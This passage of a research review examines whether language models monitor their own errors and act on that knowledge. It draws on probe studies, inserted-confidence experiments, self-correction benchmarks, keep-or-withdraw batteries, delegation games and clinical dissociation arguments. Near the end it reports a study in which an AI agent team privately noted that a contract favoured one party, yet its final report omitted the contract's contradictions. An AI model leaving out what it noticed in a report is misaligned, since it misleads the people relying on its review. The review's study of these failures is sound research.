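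*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) makes a fairer comparison on questions about cause and effect. It subtracts the accuracy of a model's answers from a probe's accuracy on the same questions, and checks that the probe's answer reverses when the evidence does. In the clinical study, the probe classified 96% of cases correctly and the written answers were correct for 70%, a gap of 26 points.

Even this gap may be overstated, because a computer program graded the written answers by looking for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better version of the program raised sensitivity from 45.1% to 72.9%. The hazards also included 21 privacy cases, where a sensible answer might not mention a doctor or an emergency.

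The probe also had an advantage, because the source of a case helped predict whether it contained a hazard. A doctor wrote half of the cases, and 66% of these contained a hazard, compared with 6% of the other half, which were real messages from patients. A probe that detected only the source of each case would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The actual probe already reached 0.96 at the first layer, which suggests that much of its success came from the wording. Testing it separately on each half would show how much it depended on the source.

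Basu and colleagues tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards. One used Steerling-8B, a model with a built-in layer of named concepts that researchers can turn up or down. The other three used Qwen. The table gives the best result for each method, according to the researchers, and a random control for the first method.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
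| Steerling: turning off hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: turning off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: setting 20 hazard-related features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: adding a correction at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: adding a correction at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The first method did no better than chance. The second changed nothing, even with random features, so it may have been too weak. The last two are almost the same method, since each added the average difference between hazards the model had caught and hazards it had missed. The probe detected a different distinction, between hazardous and harmless cases, so the limited success of these two methods is weak evidence that the probe's information cannot guide the model.

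The partial success of these last two methods is also hard to interpret, because the counts cover only hazardous cases. A method that made Qwen report a hazard more often, whether or not one was present, would produce a similar result.

### Inserting doubt after an error

The clinical study looked for accurate internal signals that models fail to act on. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) reports nearly the opposite pattern, in which models rarely flag their own errors but can sometimes correct them when a researcher flags them.

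Theron had four models of 7 to 15 billion parameters solve mathematics problems step by step. After each step, the models rated their confidence in that step and in the whole solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first error in each faulty solution. At that step, the four models' average confidence was between 95% and 99.9%. Confidence in the solution fell by ten points or more at fewer than 9% of errors in Llama and fewer than 2% in the others. Among steps at the same position in a solution, confidence in the solution distinguished correct from faulty work with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.56.

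Theron then cut solutions off after the first error, replaced both ratings with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. He did the same after correct steps in sound solutions.

| Model | Errors repaired after "95%" | Errors repaired after "10%" | Sound solutions still right after "95%" | Sound solutions still right after "10%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
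| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

A low rating helped every model to repair errors and made every model spoil more sound work. Whether it is worth inserting depends on how often the step really is wrong. The break-even point is

share of flagged steps that must be wrong = loss on sound work ÷ (gain on errors + loss on sound work)

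For Llama, this is 13.0 ÷ (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%.

Telling the models to re-examine their work whenever confidence in the solution fell below 50% raised repairs further, to 38.5% in Phi-4. But the models rechecked their work as often after correct steps as after errors. Following a 10% rating, Llama did so 92% of the time in both cases, and Phi-4 84%. The inserted rating prompts a check, which sometimes finds the error. It works as an external compensation, like telling Stuss's patients that the sorting rule had changed.

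### Why the models do not flag their errors

Theron leaves three explanations open. A model may tend to continue as if a step were right once it has written it. It may be unable to recognise the error at all. Or it may have some internal uncertainty that the percentages it writes don't reflect.

Phi-4 is better at mathematics than the other three models but no better at flagging its own errors. Theron chose problems that each model solved only some of the time, so Phi-4 faced harder ones. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against lack of ability as the explanation. Theron suggests showing a model its own unfinished solution in a fresh prompt. If the model then found the error, that would support the first explanation.

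In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. He defined the "blind spot" as the relative drop in this success rate when the error was in the model's reply instead of the user's message. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%.

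These models could evidently correct the planted errors, so inability does not explain the blind spot. Tsui traces it to training examples that rarely show anyone correcting a mistake. Training one Llama model further on 5,306 examples, many of them including corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%.

The results for natural errors are much less encouraging. When Tsui presented small models with their own errors as if a user had made them, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have been unable to see the other errors, or may have seen them but been unable to correct them. Inability therefore remains a serious explanation for the errors in Theron's study, which were also natural.

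The third explanation requires evidence from inside the model. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes to detect wrong solutions to mathematics problems. On 200 new problems, their probe for a three-billion-parameter Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence.

But the probe may mostly detect hard problems. Its scores for right and wrong solutions to the same problem differed by an amount that corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.65, assuming the scores follow bell curves of equal width. If the probe mostly detects difficulty, that would explain why it helped little in choosing among 12 attempts at a problem. Its choices were right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for random choices and 75% for the most common answer. A model could use a signal of difficulty to decide when to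 abstain, but not to find which step to fix.

### Tests on larger models

The models in the invented-name, clinical and inserted-doubt experiments are small, with 1 to 15 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues also trained a probe on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and report an AUROC of 0.977. That model solved only 33% of the problems, fewer than the 35% solved by a 1.5-billion-parameter version. Such a low score suggests many of its solutions were cut short or misgraded, and a probe could easily detect an unfinished solution.

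Yuan and colleagues conclude that the error signal cannot be used to correct reasoning, but they tested this only on models with three and seven billion parameters. In one test, these models retried only when their first answer was wrong, and their accuracy rose by just one percentage point, so even perfect error detection would hardly have helped them without a better way to repair errors.

The blind spot extends to larger models. Tsui measured an average blind spot of 41% in Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4. On trivial questions, such as 1 + 1, the model recovered from 99.7% of a user's errors but only 43% of identical errors in its own reply. Models trained to reason at length before answering had little or no blind spot.

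In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave school-level problems to four reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters and planted arithmetic errors early in their reasoning. In 55% to 78% of cases, the three DeepSeek models ended their reasoning with a wrong result but still gave the right final answer. The researchers extracted a direction that distinguishes these recoveries from ordinary solutions, and steering the models with it made them better at finding mistakes.

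The models rarely recovered in this way from their own errors. On the same kind of problem without planted errors, only about 5% to 11% of wrong reasoning led to a right answer. These models can easily correct a planted slip such as 3 + 4 = 6, but their own errors tend to occur where the problem is difficult for them.

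## A benchmark built on the monitoring and control framework

Probes and steering require access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give outsiders for their strongest models. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) instead tested 20 models using only their replies. The benchmark is based on Nelson and Narens's account, and its results were used to sort the models by whether they seemed to have monitoring, control or both.

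### Keep or withdraw

The battery has 524 questions in six tasks.

| Task | Questions | What the model does, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 98 | Works out which object an invented word refers to |
| Metacognition | 90 | Judges a claim true or false and rates its confidence from 1 to 5 |
| Social cognition | 116 | Decides whether "some students passed" is true when all of them did |
| Attention | 60 | Chooses between two readings of an ambiguous passage |
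| Executive functions | 88 | Picks the larger of 0.000999 and 0.00100 |
| Prospective regulation | 72 | Chooses whether to answer, ask for a hint or decline |

In the first five tasks, the model picks one of two options. Cacioli then asks it whether to keep or withdraw the answer, and whether to bet that the answer is right. This adapts the free-report procedure, though the sample questions mention no reward or penalty.

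The sixth task came from a competition run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. Burnell and Kelly announced it on 17 March in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026). They listed ten abilities they expect to matter for general intelligence in AI, and invited outsiders to design tests for the five they considered least well covered: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had a month to compete for $200,000 in prizes. For such tests, the organisers plan to keep the questions secret, give them to both models and a representative sample of adults, and place each model within the range of human scores. But Cacioli has published the battery's questions and leaves a comparison with people for later, so there is no human standard yet for a good score.

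The main score is the withdrawal difference:

withdrawal difference = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It withdraws 12 of its 20 wrong answers (60%) and 8 of its 80 right ones (10%), so its withdrawal difference is 50 points. A model that withdraws all of its answers or none of them scores zero.

The withdrawal difference compares decisions with whether the answers were correct, whereas coupling compares them with confidence. Paul, who ignored his confidence when choosing which answers to give, withheld two of his four wrong answers and two of his six right ones. His withdrawal difference is therefore 17 points, although his coupling is zero. This difference is due to chance, since he had only ten answers, but several of the battery's results also depend on a handful of errors.

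### Three profiles

Cacioli used three cut-offs to define three profiles.

| Profile | Cut-off | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket confidence | Keeps at least 95% of answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro; Qwen 80B Thinking |
| Blanket withdrawal | Keeps at most 10% of answers | DeepSeek R1 |
| Selective sensitivity | Withdrawal difference of at least 15 points | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (39.4) and Haiku 4.5 (31.6); GPT-5.4 (27.9) and its mini version (23.0); Qwen Coder 480B (31.2), 80B Instruct (29.5) and 235B (23.1); Gemma 3 12B (21.0) |

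The other six models fit none of the profiles overall. GLM-5 missed the last profile by 0.4 points. Moving the cut-offs by five percentage points reclassifies nine or ten of the 20 models, so the profiles are better read as labels for parts of a continuous range than as distinct types.

Accuracy and withdrawal difference look roughly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.16. Cacioli reports that the ranking by accuracy is nearly the reverse of the ranking by withdrawal difference, but a reversal would make the correlation strongly negative. Some models do fit that description. Leaving out DeepSeek R1, GLM-5 came first for accuracy and ninth for withdrawal difference, while Claude Haiku 4.5 came thirteenth and second. But GPT-5.4 nano came near the bottom of both rankings.

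Claude Sonnet 4.6's first place in the second ranking is also shaky. Its 39.4 points are the average of its scores on five tasks, including 93.0 on executive functions, where it made only two errors. It withdrew both, along with about 7% of its correct answers. Without that task, its average would be 26.0.

In November, *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) corrected several errors in the data and reanalysed the first five tasks, this time pooling each model's answers. In the reanalysis, Sonnet withdrew 28% of its wrong answers and 3% of its right ones, a difference of 25 points that ranks it fifth. Haiku ranks first, with a difference of 40 points.

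With the correction applied, DeepSeek R1 still withdrew nearly all of its answers. It kept only 24 of 452 and withdrew 95% of the right ones. It withdrew all six of its wrong answers, but a model withdrawing answers at random at that rate would do the same more than 70% of the time. It is also unclear what R1 took "withdraw" to mean, since in 171 of its 428 withdrawals it also bet that the answer was right.

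### What constant keeping can mean

The five models keep nearly everything, which Cacioli describes in the original paper as consistent with monitoring without control. That would make them like Ruth, but a withdrawal difference near zero would fit Tom, who monitors poorly, equally well.

The few answers that these models did withdraw are more informative. The counts below follow from the rates in the corrected analysis.

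| Model | Wrong answers withdrawn | Right answers withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 30 | 0 of 422 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 22 | 1 of 430 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 of 22 | 12 of 430 |
| Qwen 80B Thinking | 1 of 27 | 3 of 425 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 24 | 17 of 428 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro withdrew three answers, and all three were wrong. If it had picked them at random, the chance of that would be about 1 in 3,800. So its monitoring has some influence on what it withdraws, and it may withdraw so few answers because its threshold for keeping one is very low. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, withdrew right and wrong answers at the same rate of about 4%.

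These models can express useful doubt when asked for a numerical confidence rating. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) had 33 models, including all 20 from the battery, answer questions from the exam collection MMLU and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The five models that kept nearly everything had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77, so they are unlikely to lack monitoring in general. But the questions were different from those in the battery, so the ratings do not show that Gemini 3.1 Pro doubted the 23 wrong answers it kept there.

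Across the 20 models, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones through keep-or-withdraw and betting decisions in the battery did not correlate with the ability to do so through confidence ratings on MMLU. Gemma 3 12B was one of the eight selective models, but its MMLU confidence ratings had an AUROC of 0.505, close to chance.

Selective models can also fail to notice an error when the question is misleading. The learning task includes six trick questions, and 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong while keeping and betting on every answer. Those 17 must include most of the selective models. If a question makes the wrong option look obviously right, a model that acts on its confidence will keep the wrong answer.

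Keeping every answer can even be the right policy. When a model chooses between two options, it should consider its choice at least 50% likely to be right. If a right answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses, 50% is also the threshold for answering, so a well-calibrated model has no reason to withdraw any answer. The battery's first five tasks cannot distinguish a model that keeps every answer for this reason from one that ignores its doubts. Stating a penalty for wrong answers and then raising it would help, as it did with Ruth and Tom.

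Some of the recorded decisions to keep may instead be an artifact of the software. In the sixth task, the test program recorded nearly all of R1's refusals to answer as decisions to keep and bet. Cacioli warns that the same error cannot be ruled out in the other five tasks, because the published data do not include the models' full replies to them.

### When a hint is worth asking for

The sixth task tests whether models adjust their approach before answering. A direct answer earns one point if right and nothing if wrong. A model that asks for a hint can earn at most half a point, and one that declines gets a quarter of a point. If *p* is the chance of being right without a hint and *q* the chance with one, the average scores are:

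- answering directly: *p*
- asking for a hint: *q* ÷ 2
- declining: 1/4

Since *q* cannot exceed 1, answering directly is best whenever *p* is above one half.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 71 of the 72 questions (98.6%) directly. Cacioli's paper contrasts this with Sonnet's high withdrawal difference and concludes that Sonnet monitors its answers without regulating its approach. But Sonnet's score of 0.910 implies that 65 of the 71 direct answers counted as right, so asking for a hint would have been a mistake on most of the questions.

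Sonnet's six errors also limit how many hints could have raised its score. A hint raises the expected score only on a question that Sonnet would get wrong more than half the time, and a dozen such questions would be expected to produce more than six errors. So there were probably no more than about 12 of them. Even if Sonnet had asked for hints on exactly the six questions it got wrong, and then answered them all correctly, it would have gained three points and scored 0.951. Each hint on a question it could already answer would have lowered its total by half a point.

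The true number of errors may be lower still. The grading program compared each answer with a fixed text, so it rejected (1 + √5)/2 where the expected answer was "golden ratio". In the November correction, Cacioli found that across all the models, 83 of the 168 answers marked wrong in this task were right.

GPT-5.4 also answered 71 questions directly and got about 60 right, so it had more to gain from hints, though still at most 5.5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for ten hints and declined once, and Cacioli calls it the only top model that both monitors and regulates. The task does not record what Haiku would have answered without those hints, so we can't tell whether it chose them well. Boldt and colleagues avoided this problem in their reminder study by measuring each player's accuracy with and without help.

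The share of questions answered directly is a poor measure of regulation. Cacioli prefers it to counts of hints and refusals because those could reflect general caution. But every question a model doesn't answer directly counts as a hint or a refusal, so caution affects all three measures. A better test would include many questions that the models usually get wrong and vary the penalty for taking a hint.

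The original paper also reports a correlation of only 0.17 between withdrawal difference and the share of direct answers. With 20 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.29 to 0.57, and Cacioli accepts that this does not establish independence. The case for a dissociation therefore depends mainly on individual models. Sonnet, the leading example, behaved almost as a good player would.

### Delegating to a teammate

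A model's "withdraw" reply in the battery doesn't change its answer or its score, so it works much like a confidence rating with two levels. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, devised two games in which the model has to use what it knows about itself to do well. The idea comes from research on animals, which cannot rate their confidence but can learn to skip a trial when they are unsure.

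In the Delegate Game, the model answers each question itself or passes it to a teammate, aiming to maximise the team's number of right answers. It first sees the teammate's results on 50 earlier questions. A good player delegates whenever its own chance of being right is lower than the teammate's. Suppose the model would get 50% of the questions right and the teammate 60%. If the model delegated exactly the questions it would get wrong, the team would get 80% right (50% plus 60% of the other 50%). If it delegated at random, the team would score between 50% and 60%.

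Ackerman tested models released in 2024 and 2025 on science questions from GPQA and factual questions from SimpleQA, in both multiple-choice and short-answer form. He checked whether models delegated more of the questions they had earlier got wrong without a teammate, after controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. Many did, but the highest correlation was only 0.3.

That correlation can be low because a model's confidence in its answers is inaccurate or because its confidence has little effect on whether it delegates. Ackerman therefore also measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the multiple-choice options when answering alone. A more even spread indicates more uncertainty, whether or not the answer is correct. This measure predicted delegation better, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 in the best model, and it comes closer to measuring coupling.

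Nearly all the models delegated more to a better teammate, so they adjusted their threshold in the right direction. Some still rarely delegated even when the teammate had answered every earlier question correctly, and OpenAI's models were especially likely to answer questions themselves. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever raised the team's score above what the better partner would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

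Models often decided whether to delegate based on the type of question instead of their own uncertainty. Several delegated more when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Their explanations were also unreliable. Claude Opus 4.1 put its own earlier score at 22% in one reply and 64% in another, although nobody had told it its score.

Ackerman compared delegation with two simpler methods. When he asked models directly how confident they were, their ratings depended more on visible signs of difficulty than their delegation did, and usually less on how they had spread their probability across the possible answers. He also let models pass on a question, with one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong one. Passing was more closely related to the models' estimates of how many educated people would know the answer than delegating was. A model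 can therefore appear to be monitoring itself when it is passing on questions it judges to be hard for most people.

### A second chance

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can predict what it would answer. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer. The prompt states, sometimes falsely, that the answer was wrong and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it said and avoid repeating it.

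Models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, so Ackerman also ran a version in which the prompt said only that the earlier response had been lost. The score is

(change rate in the game − change rate after "lost") ÷ (100% − change rate after "lost")

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game scores 40 ÷ 80, or 0.5. The best models made only about half the change they should have.

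A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making its answers more erratic. On both sets of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers in ways that none of these strategies explained. For example, they tended to switch to the option that had been their second choice.

A model could also succeed without self-knowledge. When it is told that its answer was wrong, it may treat the most obvious option as ruled out and choose the next most plausible one, which requires a judgement about the question rather than about itself. Questions on which two models gave different answers could test for this. A model that can predict its own answers should avoid its own earlier answer more than the other model's.

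## What the human and model cases have in common and where they differ

Teuber's card sorter placed cards that he had just called wrong. The more compulsive players in Boldt and colleagues' study turned down reminders worth having, and some of the models Ackerman tested rarely delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. These failures look alike, but noticing a problem leads to compensation only through several steps, and the experiments differ in which steps they tested.

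### Where compensation can fail

There may be no error signal, as with Tom, whose confidence was the same for every answer. Or a signal may exist but not affect what the person says, which is one explanation of the paralysed patients who shift their grip on a tray. People who hide a deficit out of pride also fit this description. In Ruth's case, the signal affected her report but not her actions. A signal can also guide action through a threshold that doesn't change with the stakes.

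The other two possibilities have little to do with metacognition. A player may have no incentive to compensate, for example when wrong answers carry no penalty. Or the player may be unable to compensate, as when a model detects a possible error in its working but cannot find a better solution.

The table applies these six locations to 14 cases. "Excluded" means the results or set-up rule out a failure at that step as the main explanation. "Open" covers everything else, including untested steps.

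| Case | No signal | Signal misses report | Signal misses action | Threshold ignores stakes | No incentive | Unable to compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teuber's card sorter | excluded | excluded | open | open | open | excluded |
| Vaghi and colleagues, OCD patients, bucket task | open | open | open | open | open | excluded |
| Boldt and colleagues, compulsive players, reminders | open | open | open | open | open | excluded |
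| Moro and colleagues, deniers who shifted their grip | open | open | open | open | excluded | excluded |
| Danion and colleagues, schizophrenia, free report | open | open | open | excluded | open | excluded |
| Bacon and colleagues, schizophrenia, study time | excluded | excluded | open | open | open | open |
| Moulin and colleagues, Alzheimer's disease, repeated words | open | open | open | open | open | open |
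| Schmied and colleagues, Gemma 2 27B, buttons | open | open | open | open | open | excluded |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini, science questions | excluded | excluded | open | open | open | open |
| Moon, small models given a probability | excluded | excluded | open | open | open | excluded |
| Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o, stated thresholds | excluded | open | excluded | open | open | excluded |
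| Galeone and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B, invented names | excluded | open | open | open | open | excluded |
| Theron, errors in mathematics | open | open | open | open | open | open |
| Cacioli, Gemini 2.5 Pro, keep or withdraw | open | open | open | open | open | excluded |

None of these cases can be narrowed to a single location. Teuber's card sorter and Moon's small models have identical rows, so the same three explanations remain for both. But the man worked out for himself that his next card was wrong, which is evidence of good monitoring. Moon put the probability in the prompt, so the models' row only rules out poor monitoring as the cause of their failure.

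The evidence on incentives is the weakest. Moro and colleagues' patients adjusted their grip, so they had some reason to. In every other case, a missing incentive could still explain the behaviour. Danion and colleagues came closest to ruling this out, because their patients grew more cautious when money was at stake. The card sorter lost nothing by being wrong, and Cacioli's sample questions carry no penalty for keeping a bad answer.

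Most of the experiments rule out inability to act, because the remedy is easy, such as passing on a question or moving a bucket. The exceptions are tasks where the remedy takes skill. Bacon and colleagues' patients had no good technique for memorising words, GPT-5-mini had to convert a penalty into a threshold, and Theron's models corrected only a minority of their errors even after he inserted a low confidence rating.

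### The argument for separate mechanisms

Suppose researchers did find clean cases of both kinds, with some patients who describe a deficit and do nothing about it and others who compensate for a deficit they deny. The usual conclusion would be that reporting and compensating depend on separate mechanisms. It rests on five premises:

1. The patients' scores really differ in opposite directions.
2. The normal mind consists of partly independent components.
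3. Brain damage impairs or removes components but does not create new ones.
4. The patients had the same set of components before their injuries.
5. No single system would explain the scores as well.

Davies describes the middle three as working assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology, called modularity, subtractivity and universality. Subtractivity allows that a patient may compensate by finding a new use for components that still work.

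In the 1960s, the dominant theory held that memories reach long-term storage by way of short-term memory. The patient HM fit this theory, because after surgery he could repeat six digits but could not retain new events. KF, a patient with a severe head injury, did not fit it. Given two digits, he could recall only the first, yet he learned word pairs normally. If long-term learning depended on the short-term store he had lost, he should have failed to learn the word pairs too. This dissociation helped move psychologists towards theories with more than one route into long-term memory.

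### Objections and replies

Shallice's crossover between patients rules out the explanation that one task is harder, provided that losing some of a resource never improves performance. That condition may not hold, so Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter test called reversed association. It requires one comparison in which scores on both tasks rise together and another in which one score rises while the other falls. A single process cannot produce both patterns if performance on each task only improves, or only worsens, as the process becomes more efficient.

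Even this test does not show that two processes are independent, as Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, prove with a counter-example. Let one process have efficiency *p* and let the other be fixed by it at −*p*². If the score on one task is *p* and the score on the other is the sum of the two processes, then:

second score = *p* − *p*²

Both scores rise as *p* increases from 0.1 to 0.4, with the second going from 0.09 to 0.24. As *p* increases from 0.6 to 0.9, the second score falls from 0.24 to 0.09. The association reverses even though one process completely determines the other. In Nelson and Narens's account, control relies on information from monitoring, so a reversed association between the two would not show that they are independent.

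Unreliable tests can undermine the first premise. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, explain that scores on an unreliable test vary by chance and correlate less with other tests, which makes false dissociations more likely. The bucket task's coupling score has this problem. But ignoring the correlation can hide real dissociations. If two scores nearly always go together, a patient with two extreme scores may be typical, while one with two middling scores that don't match is unusual. Bates and colleagues found that when tests were highly correlated, researchers who looked only for a high score paired with a low one would miss many such unusual patients.

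Researchers may also pick out the patients who fit the pattern. Suppose that in a clinic of 200 patients, scores for reporting and compensating follow bell curves and are correlated at 0.5. By ordinary variation alone, four or five patients would score at least two standard deviations higher on reporting than on compensating, and about as many would show the reverse. A paper describing one patient from each group would contain a double dissociation. Juola and Plunkett (2022) make this argument in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, using a single-mechanism network whose apparent dissociations were the tails of a bell curve. *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* adds that researchers who study only extreme cases bias themselves towards seeing the brain as a set of separate parts, which casts doubt on the second premise as well.

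The remedy is to report everyone's results and retest the extreme cases, since differences due to chance should shrink on retesting. Moro and colleagues published the grip of all 12 patients, so readers can see that the grips formed a continuous range.

The last objection is that damage to a single system can produce opposite deficits. Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* gives the example of writing on a blackboard and picking fruit, which both normally use the legs and the right hand. Someone who injures the right hand can still pick fruit with the left but cannot write, while someone with injured legs can write from a chair but cannot reach the fruit. Each injury leaves a workaround for only one of the tasks. Similarly, a patient who knows about a deficit may fail to compensate because no workaround is available, even though the link between knowledge and action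 is intact.

Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, produced opposite deficits in a simulation. They trained ten simple networks to link 80 written words to their meanings, copied each one ten times and removed connections at random. When they damaged the connections from spelling to meaning, most networks did worse on abstract words, but some did worse on concrete ones. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, had already objected that a few units in a small network can act as modules, and that avoiding this can take tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of units. Malharin and colleagues' networks, with 51 input and 113 output units each, may have this weakness. Bullinaria did produce opposite deficits in a simple network trained on regular and irregular patterns instead of words, but only by carefully balancing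 how often the patterns occurred against how regular they were, and by using two kinds of damage.

These objections defeat the idea that a double dissociation proves separate mechanisms, but evidence from patients is still informative. Chater accepts that even a single dissociation is strong evidence when a whole class of theories cannot reproduce it. If the shifted grip on the tray is a response to the paralysis, it refutes any theory on which people must be able to state a fact before they can act on it. Similar cases make this more plausible. Bell and Halligan describe patients who cannot identify familiar faces but whose skin responds to them, and patients with amnesia who improve with practice on a test they do not remember taking. These cases separate reporting information from using it in other ways, but they are not evidence that monitoring and control are separate components.

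### Why the argument does not transfer to models

The third and fourth premises fail for language models. Gemma 2 2B invented facts about imaginary places without having been damaged, and it differs in design and training history from Llama 3.2 1B, which refused such questions, whereas the two patients in a comparison are assumed to have had brains that were once organised alike. Developmental disorders are a closer parallel because they too arise while the system is forming. McClelland and Lupyan (2003), in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, argue that different developmental anomalies can produce contrasting deficits in a single system, so the inference is especially weak in developmental cases.

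Most models also lack a healthy baseline. Relatives can confirm that a stroke patient used to be able to lift a tray with two hands, but a model that has always answered too readily has not lost an earlier ability. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) created a baseline by quantizing four models, which means storing their weights with fewer bits to save memory, at the expense of rounding the numbers. They compared the 8-bit and 4-bit versions of each model with the 16-bit original.

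The models could not report whether they had been quantized. When asked about it, the 8-bit versions answered much as the originals did, and the 4-bit versions' answers changed in no consistent direction. Yet from the first quantized layer onwards, a probe could tell the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions apart with nearly 100% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Izawa and colleagues then trained a small add-on that let the models state their own bit-width perfectly. It failed on other quantization methods, labelling every 8-bit model as 16-bit, so it had learned to recognise particular traces of rounding rather than quantization in general.

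The probe had an advantage over the models because it learned from labelled examples of all three versions. A quantized model has only its own activations and no record of the original. The probe may also have detected differences that were not deficits. The text from the 8-bit and 16-bit versions was almost indistinguishable, so the 8-bit versions may have been barely impaired.

### When saying and doing are both text

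A patient's grip and the patient's answer to a question are different kinds of events, whereas a model's action and report are both text and may come from separate runs that share no memory. A mismatch between the model's report and action may then mean only that two prompts led to different processing, as in Nik Khah's game with the dishonest source.

*A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) describes experiments that planted contradictions in four documents and compared how well a single AI agent and a hidden team of agents, each of which saw only part of a document, found them. Claude Opus 4.7, with extended reasoning, missed 23% of the contradictions alone and 74% as a team. In one run, agents noted privately that a contract looked mutual but favoured one party throughout, while the team's final report mentioned none of the contract's four contradictions. The paper treats this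 as a defect that the model saw and did not report. But the notes and the report came from a team rather than one continuous reviewer, and an agent can notice that a contract is one-sided without noticing that two of its clauses conflict.

The wording of a prompt can also create or remove a model's dissociation. One added line made Moon's models abstain far more often, and a paraphrase made Gemma 3 follow thresholds that it had largely ignored. Wording affects patients too, as Teuber found when he warned his patients that the sorting rule would change. But a patient has the same injury in every test, and clinicians can compare the results with how the person manages at home. A model has no unprompted everyday behaviour to compare with, so a finding is about the combination of model and prompt.

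Researchers can run the same model twice from exactly the same point and change only one thing. Theron did this with his inserted confidence ratings, so the difference in repairs must come from the rating. Researchers cannot do the same with patients who have OCD, because they cannot change only a patient's confidence, and patients remember earlier tests.

However, rerunning a model does not add subjects. Sixty-four games played by Gemma 2 27B give a precise picture of only that model. Steering a model's activations far enough may also produce a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

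### Clinical words for models

Izawa and colleagues defend the word anosognosia as a functional analogy, since in both cases a system's view of its abilities does not match its actual abilities. They say the main difference is that the patients' monitoring was damaged, while the models probably never developed any. Some patients regain awareness of their paralysis after watching a video of themselves, so the researchers tried the equivalent by showing the models their own text, but it did not help. The two tests differ, however, because a video plainly shows that an arm does not move, while the models' text contained almost no trace of quantization.

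*A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* rejects anosognosia as a description of the team that reviewed the contract, because the team's private notes appear to show that it recognised the problem. It prefers anosodiaphoria, the term for patients who acknowledge a deficit but are indifferent to it, and calls this "a behavioral analogue, not a diagnosis". The distinction is useful because it places the failure after recognition. However, the term fits badly, since anosodiaphoria concerns a person's own impairment and these contradictions were in a contract. In the same study, neither an AI judge nor a search for set phrases could reliably count how often reports gave unjustified reassurance.

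A search for direct arguments against calling models anosognosic found only a more general one. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that human and model judgement differ at seven stages, including metacognition. On their view, models continue patterns in text and do not form beliefs, so invented facts are "not anomalous failure modes of an otherwise epistemic system". If so, "anosognosic" is misleading, because it implies that a function models never had is broken. But they also hold that nothing inside a model distinguishes a true continuation from a false one. That is hard to reconcile with Ferrando and colleagues' finding that a feature for unfamiliar names in Gemma 2 2B affected whether the model refused to answer.

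Bell and Halligan call clinical terms such as amnesia shorthand for behaviour that still needs an explanation, even in human patients. For a model, it is usually clearer to name the signal and the output it fails to affect. The term anosognosia would fit best if a model lost an ability but kept predicting its old level of success. Quantization could produce such a case, but asking a model about its bit-width does not test for it. Researchers would need to ask the 16-bit and 4-bit versions how many questions they expect to get right, then compare each version's prediction with its score.

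## How to design and read a metacognition evaluation

A model that answers too many questions may be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong, or it may be able to tell and answer anyway. Better confidence training might help in the first case but not in the second. For questions with known answers, the following procedure can separate the two:

1. Make the model answer every question.
2. Measure its confidence in at least two ways before mentioning abstention.
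3. Offer a compensating action, such as abstaining or asking for help, at several stakes.
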